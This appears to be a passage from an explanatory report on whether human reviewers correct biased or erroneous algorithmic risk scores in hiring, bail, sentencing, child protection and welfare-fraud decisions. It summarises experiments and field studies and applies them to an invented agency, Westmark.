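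This is bad news for an agency that buys a tool because it is more accurate than its staff and then has the same staff check it. However, results varied a lot between tasks around the average, and the experiments date from before mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than current systems. An agency also can't use the meta-analysis to fill in the formula, because a human-AI combination can become more accurate while the disparity between groups grows, as in the invented Westmark figures.

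### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested bias directly in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for a job, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan worth about €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how well every applicant would perform as an employee and as a borrower.

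The team then trained AI models to predict that performance. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The team had first tried software that corrects for bias, but it did not work well enough for both characteristics at once, so they removed gender and nationality from the fair models. This lowered measured accuracy from about 92% to 85%. Both figures may be too high, because the team did not check the models on separate data.

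In the main experiment, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals from the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicants they picked performed well. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see the fair AI's grades and 477 to see the generic AI's. Both AI groups also saw how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers told those with the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those with the fair AI that relying on it would avoid discrimination.

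The warning made no detectable difference, as the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. When they decided alone, their choices tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also moved choices against Italians. The fair AI did not reduce the professionals' own bias by nationality. German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

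Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Distaste for discrimination can't explain why they relied on the AI so little, because they relied on the fair AI just as little.

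People can ignore most of an AI's recommendations and still discriminate because of it. For example, professionals choosing between an equally good man and woman might pick the woman 52 times out of 100 without AI. If an AI recommends the man every time, and they follow it in 10 choices and decide the other 90 as they would have anyway, they pick the woman about 47 times, so their overall preference switches from women to men. Their own preferences partly cancel out across a large group, while the AI pushes everyone in the same direction.

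The paper also concludes that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it agreed with them. The measurements support a weaker claim than this kind of selective adherence, because personal preferences affected choices by the same amount in all three arms. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that prefers men, even if he pays no more attention to its advice than anyone else does. The constant effect is also mildly reassuring, since the researchers had worried that prejudiced people might use a fair AI's grades as a baseline for discriminating more precisely.

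The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well because it was large, its participants did this kind of work for a living, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance. But the stakes were only a few euros, and speed at addition is a poor proxy for performance in most jobs. Some of the 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews doubted that an AI could rate an interview, which may be a sensible reason to ignore its grades. The experiment measured whom people chose rather than how many wrongful flags they rejected, so it cannot be used to estimate c.

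### Following a biased AI nine times out of ten

An American experiment found much greater deference. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI that had racial preferences. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). People who worked without AI, or with a neutral AI, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI was biased, participants' choices mirrored its bias. They resisted a little if the bias was severe, but the trade publication HR Dive reports that they still followed the suggestions about 90% of the time.

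If Mark rejected only one in ten wrongful flags, his review would bring a wrongful rate of 20% down to 18%.

It isn't clear why one group mostly ignored the AI and the other almost always followed it. One plausible reason is that the Washington candidates were equally qualified, so their résumés gave no one a reason to disagree with the AI. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and the professionals could see how the AI had weighed each of these. An official with Ana's payslips in front of him is closer to the European situation, while one who has to pick five interviewees from fifty similar applications is closer to the Washington one.

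When a Black candidate and a white candidate are equally qualified, reviewers also cannot see the bias in a single case, because choosing to interview the white candidate is always defensible. Telling reviewers to examine each recommendation carefully would therefore not help much.

In the experiment, bias was 13% lower among reviewers who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone links a group with good or bad qualities. That is useful for such an easy step, but it leaves most of the bias in place. Replacing the biased AI with a neutral one removed the racial difference. In the European experiment, the fair AI removed the gender difference but not the nationality difference. Repairing the tool is therefore likely to achieve more than warning its users, provided the users have no strong bias of their own.

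### A trial with real defendants

Laboratory studies can't show how officials behave when someone's liberty depends on the decision. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The researchers randomised, case by case, whether the judge saw the recommendation.

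The researchers analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those enrolled, so the results are interim. The tool had some influence on the judge, whose decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the recommendation was visible and 70% when it was hidden, based on counts in a 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. But the judge set cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, while the tool recommended it in 36%.

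The extra agreement did not make the decisions measurably better. Showing the judge the recommendation had no significant effect on the share of wrong decisions, on needless bail, or on releases that ended in a new crime. The researchers also found no significant effect when they looked separately at white and non-white defendants, or at men and women. Women made up only about a fifth of the cases, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on them.

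#### Selective labels

The researchers had to get around the problem of selective labels to reach these results. The court can observe how someone behaves on a signature bond only if the judge grants one, so when the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble without it. Needless bail always falls among these cases, so the court can't count it directly.

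Random assignment solves this problem when comparing the judge alone with the judge using the tool. Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Without the tool, the judge releases 560 people who commit no new crime and 150 who do. With the tool, the figures are 590 and 145. Nobody knows how many of the remaining defendants were harmless, but because cases were assigned at random, both arms should contain the same number of harmless people, apart from random variation. If the judge released 30 more of them with the tool, 30 fewer must have received needless bail. Harmful releases also fell by 5, so the tool prevented 35 errors per 1,000 cases, although the total number of errors in each arm remains unknown.

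Let TN be the share of all defendants who are harmless and released, and FP the share who are harmless and have to post bail. TN + FP is the same in both arms, so FP with AI − FP without AI = TN without AI − TN with AI. Both terms on the right-hand side are observable. The method requires that the tool affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so a judge who told defendants their scores could make the estimate invalid.

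Comparing the judge's decisions with the AI's alone is harder, because the tool never decided a case. When it recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the court later saw what the person did. But in 159 cases the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so nobody can observe whether the tool was right. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest and largest differences compatible with the data. This range narrows as the judge and the tool agree more often.

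#### What the judge added

The range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. This held for non-white defendants, and the tool's overall error rate for them was also significantly higher than the judge's. The evidence was unclear for white defendants and for women.

The judge made fewer needless cash bail decisions with the tool than the tool would have made alone, but did about as well without the tool. A county that compared only the judge using the tool with the tool alone could report that human review had corrected a harsh algorithm, especially for non-white defendants. It would miss that the protection came from the judge's own skill, and that defendants would have been about as well protected if the county had never used the tool. The researchers also checked the cases in which the tool recommended cash bail, and found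 no sign that seeing the recommendation made the judge better at identifying people who did not need it.

The result does not fit easily with the meta-analysis, in which human-AI combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI. Here the person was better, but the combination showed no detectable gain. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on courts and finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, so Dane County may be typical.

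The choice between the judge alone and the tool alone also depends on how bad each type of error is. For new crimes in general, the data favour the judge if a needless bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a crime. Below that threshold the data are inconclusive, and they didn't favour the tool at any weighting the researchers tried. For violent crimes, the 2024 version put the threshold at 0.35, so the judge was preferable even if needless bail is considered only about a third as bad as a release that ends in violence.

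The researchers also found that the judge should see the recommendation only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were relatively high and the tool also warned of violence. This rule would lower the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open language model, in place of the PSA, and its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions. Newer models have long since surpassed Llama 3, so this is weak evidence about what an agency could buy today. But the same method can assess any system that produces a recommendation for each old case, including one that did not exist during the trial. A county could use it to screen a new tool without affecting any defendants.

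The comparison by race has a weakness, because the trial treats bail as needless if the person would not have been rearrested for a new crime. If police watch non-white residents more closely, rearrests are skewed in the same way as Westmark's enforcement records, and some needless bail will look justified. Randomising the recommendation does not correct this.

### Running the test in Westmark

The court sees outcomes for the people it releases, whereas Westmark learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. It can count wrongful investigations, but it doesn't know how many of the flags Mark rejected were correct. For the test, someone who doesn't know Mark's decisions therefore has to check every flagged claim in full, including those he rejected.

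That work limits the size of the test, and a small test can easily mislead. Suppose the twenty seeded cases are all wrongful flags, ten on citizens and ten on foreign nationals, and Mark rejects six of the flags on citizens and four of those on foreign nationals. These are the 60% and 40% rejection rates that raised the ratio from 2 to 3. But a reviewer with a 50% chance of catching each wrongful flag, whichever group it was in, would show a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, about half the time.

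To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 40%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, Westmark needs nearly 100 wrongful flags in each group. If the tool behaves as in the earlier example, between 70% and 85% of its flags are wrongful, so about 250 full checks would be enough. A city of Westmark's size could probably manage that. But if Mark makes all the judgments, the result will apply only to him. To learn about the whole department, Westmark must divide the claims among several reviewers, and it will need more claims because decisions by the same reviewer will resemble one another.

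Rejecting a suggestion should also take as much work in the test as it will on the job. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions for emissions figures taken from tables in company reports. People who had to enter a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who didn't. If Mark can reject a flag with one click during the test but will have to write a justification on the job, the test will probably overstate how many wrongful flags he will catch.

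Westmark should also pick the test reviewers at random from the staff who will do the job. In the same experiment, attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic, and people sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation. Volunteers for an AI trial may well be enthusiasts, and if so, their results would understate how well the rest of the staff can do. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect, so a bonus is unlikely to help if reviewers fail the test. The task had objectively correct answers and didn't involve social groups, so these findings concern error detection in general. Westmark would still have to measure separately whether its reviewers detect errors equally well for citizens and foreign nationals.

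## What happened when courts and welfare agencies used AI recommendations

American courts and child protection offices have used risk scores for long enough that researchers can study how reviewers responded to thousands of real recommendations. These statistical tools predate language models, and some only add up points for things like past convictions and missed court dates. Newer tools may be more accurate or more persuasive, so the effects may differ in size. But the studies mostly measure how officials behave, and officials today face much the same choice about whether to follow a recommendation.

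### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky has used algorithms since 1976 to assess defendants' risk before trial, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who Decides*. In June 2011 a state law, HB463, required judges to consider the risk level and added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and judges remained free to decide either way.

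Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

The 13-point figure overstates how many more people left jail because of the law. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that total releases rose by 4 points, and would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool every time. Many of the defendants who no longer had to post bail would probably have paid it and been released anyway. A county that evaluated the reform after three months and counted only bail decisions would have greatly overestimated its success.

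*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) separates the effect of a recommendation on judges' decisions from the effect of the risk score behind it. The tool calculated risk the same way before and after recommendations were introduced in June 2011, so the main change for low- and moderate-risk defendants was the new recommendation. High-risk defendants got no recommendation and served as a comparison group. Decisions in the two groups should have moved together if judges cared only about the information in the score, but lenient decisions rose by about half among the defendants who now had a recommendation in their favour.

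Some judges may have ignored the risk level until the law made them consider it. In a revised version of the paper, Albright (2025) estimated that judges had already been using it in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the other 20%, she put the effect of the recommendation at 30–40% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors, even though judges could see without a tool that they were low-risk.

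Albright argues that the recommendation protects judges from blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and if someone they release commits a violent crime, they can say they did what the legislature advised. She did not measure blame directly, but the explanation fits the misdemeanour cases well. It implies that an official can follow a recommendation without trusting it. Albright cites a similar pattern in immigration detention. Hausman (2024) found that release rates fell by half after ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, removed release recommendations from its tool. ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations.

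#### How the racial gap grew

Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. In an analysis of about 142,000 decisions, the recommendation then raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical scores, so higher scores among Black defendants do not explain it.

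The tool gave Black defendants higher scores on average, partly because their records contained more missed court dates and past felonies. If every judge had followed its recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so human discretion made the outcome more unequal than the tool alone would have.

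Albright found that the racial difference arose mainly because judges with many Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants. For every 10 points by which a judge's share of Black defendants was higher, the response was about 4 points weaker. Selective adherence, in which individual judges follow the recommendation for white defendants and ignore it for Black ones, was mostly not the cause. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own general response to the recommendation, three quarters of the racial difference disappeared, and the rest was not statistically significant.

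If a judge in a rural county where 2% of defendants are Black follows every lenient recommendation, and a judge in a city where 30% are Black follows none, the reform helps a nearly all-white group of defendants and leaves out most of the Black ones. Neither judge treats Black and white defendants differently, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong. An agency with several offices therefore has to compare them with each other as well as look for bias within each.

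Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover, but her data can't confirm this guess about their motives.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In most places, bail judges only have to make sure that defendants return to court and don't commit new crimes in the meantime. Judges who pass sentence also have to consider what the person deserves. Virginia gave sentencing judges a risk score to identify people convicted of nonviolent crimes whose risk of reoffending was low enough for an alternative to prison. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, Virginia piloted the tool in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002, explicitly to reduce the number of people in jail and prison.

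*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a later and fuller study by Stevenson and Doleac, found that the score lengthened sentences for people with high scores and shortened them for people with low scores. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the score less over time, as they had in Kentucky. An early version of the study found that racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the tool most. Albright reads the Virginia results as agreeing with her own, in that judges may have been more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

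The results were weak partly because of how judges treated young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so it raised the score. But judges kept giving young people lighter sentences, because courts have long considered them less to blame for what they do.

Counting these overrides as errors would be wrong, because the tool predicted reoffending and the judges were also weighing culpability, as the law allows. Green describes this as a standing conflict for officials who deal directly with the public, who have to apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to the person in front of them. If Virginia had measured its judges by how often they agreed with the score, it would have pressed them to stop weighing culpability, even though no one had decided to abandon that principle of sentencing.

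A judge may also have nowhere to send a low-risk defendant. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020), which discusses a survey of judges and their reliance on Virginia's tool, considers this possibility as a "treatment-resource hypothesis." If the county has no places in drug treatment, a judge who receives a recommendation against prison has few alternatives, and better training in reading the score will not change that.

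### Which overrides improved decisions

The results from Kentucky and Virginia are averages across judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual judges and finds very large differences between them. It covers a big city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where a tool gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases there, overriding 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations.

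More of a lenient judge's released defendants will miss court or be arrested again than a strict judge's, even if both judges are equally good at telling who is dangerous. The study therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or are arrested again. If the court had instead released the 80 defendants with the algorithm's lowest risk scores, only 11 would have missed court or been arrested again. Both release the same number of people, so the three extra failures come from the judge's choice of whom to release.

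Selective labels make the second figure hard to get, since some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released were in jail. The court's rota assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released almost all of those with low scores. The researchers extended the trend across judges to the point where a judge would release everyone, which let them estimate how the whole group would have behaved if released.

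About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all.

At a release rate above 80%, the algorithm was slightly better than chance at choosing whom to release, while most judges seem to have been slightly worse than chance. A lottery would have produced a misconduct rate of 14.7%, by the researchers' main estimate. Releasing everyone the algorithm recommended for release would have produced a rate of 13.8%.

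The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to their colleagues in age, other demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. An agency could not have told the two groups apart by monitoring override rates.

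The difference between the more and less skilled judges lay in how they used facts that the algorithm did not consider. In a survey, the more skilled judges said they gave weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on factors that predicted little, such as an address in another state. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the less skilled judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

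The researchers can say that about six of the 62 judges were better than the algorithm, but they cannot reliably say which six. They warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well any one of them performs. A court therefore could not rely on these estimates to let only the best judges override.

These results seem to contradict the Dane County trial, in which the judge imposed less needless bail than the tool would have. The Dane County judge may have been unusually good, but the studies also made different comparisons. The Dane County researchers tested the tool as it stood, and it was harsher than the judge. Angelova and colleagues in effect adjusted their algorithm's cut-off until it was exactly as lenient as each judge. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them, and a judge may be useful mainly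 for correcting that.

### Call screeners in child protection

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score on its child protection hotline since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool searches the county's records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20 that reflects the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. A call screener then decides whether to send someone to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the case instead.

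A technical fault in the county's system created an unplanned test of whether screeners notice mistakes, much like seeded cases. The system computed some inputs wrongly, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores. Screeners had changed their decisions in line with the tool when the county introduced it, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

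The screeners may not have realised that anything was broken. Suppose a family's correct score is 6 but the screen shows 17. A teacher has called because a boy came to school twice without lunch, and his mother has already explained that she changed shifts. The screener closes the report because the call doesn't sound serious. She would have done the same if she had never heard of data errors. A reviewer with her own evidence about the same risk will tend to disagree with wrong scores more often than with right ones.

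In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the county had simply followed the tool's score. The tool alone would have screened in Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than white children. The screeners reduced that gap to 9 points. In interviews, they said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they considered the tool's limitations. For example, a poor family that relies on public services has more county records than a family with private doctors, and a screener can take into account that a long file is partly a sign of poverty.

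This result covers only two of the three arrangements that Westmark had to compare, officials with AI and AI alone, so it doesn't show what the gap would have been if the screeners had never had the tool. The 20- and 9-point gaps measure how often the county investigated each group, not how often it investigated wrongly. The gap would also shrink if the screeners cleared Black families who needed help. Still, the result is the opposite of Kentucky's, where discretion widened the racial gap that the tool would have produced.

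#### A randomised trial

In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomised whether social workers could see a similar tool's score when deciding which reports to investigate. The earlier evidence lacked this comparison with officials who had no tool. When social workers had access to the score, children's hospital visits for injuries fell by roughly 30%, and racial disparities in contact with child protection narrowed.

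Hospital records are an unusually good outcome measure because they can show a child's injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family. This avoids the problem of selective labels.

The workers achieved this by better targeting their investigations at children in danger across the range of scores, not by investigating the children with the highest scores. The researchers' analysis of notes from the discussions suggests that the score let workers focus more on the details of the allegation. If so, the tool helped by assessing the family's history, so that workers could concentrate on what it couldn't assess. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect, since the trial randomised access to the tool and not what people talked about.

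### Stereotypes among Dutch civil servants

These studies can show little about how one official treats two identical recommendations about people from different groups. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested this directly in the Netherlands. Participants made an imaginary personnel decision about teachers after receiving a prediction of how well each would perform. The researchers varied whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert and, in the later experiments, whether it matched an ethnic stereotype.

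In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert when other information contradicted the advice. The researchers concluded that there was no automation bias, but people might rely too much on both kinds of adviser. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, the researchers found selective adherence, meaning that people followed the advice more often when it was negative about a teacher from a stereotyped minority. They did so whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person.

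The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, but the selective adherence did not recur. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

That may be true, and it would be encouraging, since it would mean that officials can unlearn the habit. But the third group differed from the second in profession as well as timing. Civil servants may have been less prone to selective adherence all along, or they may have answered the survey more carefully because its subject was in the news. Nobody's job depended on the answers, either. The experiments show that selective adherence can occur and is not inevitable, but they don't show how often it occurs in real offices.

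### Why some reviewers succeeded

Three explanations come up repeatedly for why human review works in some places but not others. Successful reviewers may have information the model lacks, know the tool's weaknesses, or be free to depart from its recommendations. The table compares the field cases with each explanation.

| Setting | Information the model lacked | Knowledge of the tool | Freedom to depart | Result |
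|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, Kentucky | Some | Unclear | Yes | Racial gap wider than if judges had followed the tool |
| Sentencing, Virginia | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No robust fall in reoffending |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Yes | Judges trained on the scoring | Yes | 90% of judges worse than the tool, 10% better |
| Hotline, Allegheny | Yes, the call itself | Some, from experience | Yes, with approval for the highest scores | Less reliance on wrong scores, smaller racial gap than the tool alone |
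| Child protection trial | Yes, the allegation | Unclear | Yes | Fewer injuries, smaller racial disparity |

Officials in all of these places were free to reject the AI's recommendations, so that freedom can't explain why the results differed. Officials need it to correct errors, since a screener who was not allowed to close a report could not have rejected a wrong score. But Kentucky's judges had the same freedom, and the way they used it widened a racial gap.

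Knowing how the tool works does not help much either. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city were trained in the scoring system and had a complete list of its factors, so they knew what it left out, but nine in ten still did worse than the algorithm. Allegheny's screeners described having seen scores go wrong in familiar ways, and that may be more useful than knowing how a score is calculated. Their account is plausible, but it comes from interviews, and they could have caught wrong scores without this knowledge, as the example of the boy without lunch shows.

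Information is the most promising of the three, provided it is the right information and the reviewer uses it well. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second model, which predicted the decisions of skilled and less skilled judges using only the facts the original algorithm had. The skilled judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so the additional facts they used must have helped them. The less skilled judges did worse than the model of theirs, and would have made better decisions without the additional facts.

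Those extra facts were largely the same for everyone. Judges in that city generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report that gave the defendant's race and housing situation and described the charges. The hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. A hotline screener, by contrast, hears about something that has just happened to a particular child, which bears much more directly on the question she has to answer than an out-of-state address does on whether a defendant will return to court. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), whom Angelova and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the case.

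So the evidence suggests that review helps when officials have strong evidence about the case that the tool did not use, and give it roughly the weight it deserves. This would also explain the limited gains in Kentucky, where judges were probably unwilling to take the blame for a release, and more facts about the defendant would not have changed that.

The studies can't settle the matter, though, because they measure success differently. Researchers evaluated the mid-Atlantic judges by missed hearings and new arrests, and the Allegheny screeners mainly by the racial gap in investigations. A group of reviewers could do well on one measure and badly on the other. Allegheny's screeners might look much more like the judges if researchers measured how often the screeners correctly predicted which children the county would later remove from their homes. The figures on new arrests may also reflect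 uneven policing, as in the Dane County trial.

The successes also come from only two child protection programmes, and the failures from courts. The programmes and courts differ in many ways besides information. Social workers in the trial could discuss a report with each other, while a judge decides alone. Judges in Kentucky have to win elections. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in results, and five settings are too few to separate their effects.

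Westmark could run an experiment in-house, sending the same flagged claims to comparable reviewers and randomising what each receives. Some would see the score and the basic record, some would also see payslips and the dates on which employers paid, and some would get a short description of the errors the tool usually makes about people with irregular income. If reviewers caught a larger share of the wrongful flags on foreign nationals when they had the payslips, but not when they had the description, Westmark would know to spend its money on adding better documents to the file.

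## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and when

Payslips in the file will help Ana only if Mark reads them before he has made up his mind. At present he knows that the tool has flagged her file before he opens it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual order in the public sector. The official sees the system's assessment, then confirms or changes it, and never records an independent judgment. The paper's example is RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials reportedly disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. They may have been right to agree with most of its other ratings, but it is hard to believe that they examined every case when they disagreed so rarely.

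An agency can change this order and add or hide parts of what the reviewer sees. Such changes are usually cheaper than rebuilding a model. But many of them make reviewers more or less inclined to agree with the AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes, so the agency needs a way to tell these two effects apart.

### Better judgment or more caution

Suppose Westmark redesigns Mark's screen and he then rejects more wrongful flags. He may have become better at recognising them, or he may have become more reluctant to investigate anyone, in which case he will also reject more correct flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise, separates these possibilities. It starts from the hit rate H, the share of flagged claims with a real error that Mark investigates, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of flagged claims without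 an error that he investigates.

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 15.9% becomes −1. A higher d′ means that Mark is better at telling the two kinds of claim apart. A lower c means that he needs less evidence before he investigates. (This c is a different quantity from the catch rate c in the earlier formula, which equals 1 − F here.)

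| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen | 84.1% | 15.9% | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| New screen | 93.3% | 30.9% | 1.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

In this invented example, Mark judges claims exactly as well as before, though his threshold for investigating them has dropped. If 800 of 1,000 flags are wrongful, he now needlessly investigates 247 people instead of 127, but finds fewer than 20 additional errors.

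The two rows could also describe how Mark treats citizens and foreign nationals on the same screen. He would be equally good at judging both groups, but he would demand less evidence against foreign nationals and wrongly investigate them almost twice as often. More documents might not help much, because he wouldn't be short of information. If d′ were lower for foreign nationals, better documents would be the obvious thing to try. Westmark should therefore calculate both numbers separately for each group.

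Recommendations alone can lower the threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme connected some of the words in a set of 16. Some had no AI, some saw a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people without AI, and adding an explanation brought it down by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation had no significant effect on the threshold. People who knew more about the task were better at it, but their thresholds were no more stable.

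The recommendations made the participants less cautious, though still cautious on average. The participants were laypeople solving word puzzles, and each answered only ten questions in the final test, so it could easily miss a modest change in sensitivity. Still, the study is a good reason for an agency not to rely on accuracy alone when it evaluates a new screen, because accuracy can stay the same while the errors shift towards false accusations.

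### Judging before seeing the recommendation

The obvious remedy is to have Mark decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. Agudo and colleagues tested this in two experiments modelled on RisCanvi. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three crimes and judged whether each defendant was guilty. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. The wrong assessment made people less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgment.

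Judging first can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs using an AI tool that was more accurate than they were. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their first answer, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step took them no more time. The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start performed only marginally better, because they also followed its mistakes.

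Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues cite one experiment in which judging first slightly improved predictions and another that found no difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, participants gave roughly equal weight to their own first assessment and the AI's advice in their final estimates, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. A recommendation can therefore still sway reviewers who judge first, especially when they are busy.

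A stricter version never shows the recommendation to the people who judge the case. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI decide separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In simulations using existing data from ten tasks, including predicting rearrest, this arrangement was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

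The gain came entirely from cases in which the AI was right. People who disagreed with a correct AI recommendation adopted it only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tie-breaking was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

Westmark is in the opposite position, since most of its flags are wrongful. The tool has already recommended investigating every flagged claim, so under this arrangement two people in turn would have to clear Ana. If each independently clears half of the innocent claimants, only a quarter escape investigation, compared with half under a single reviewer.

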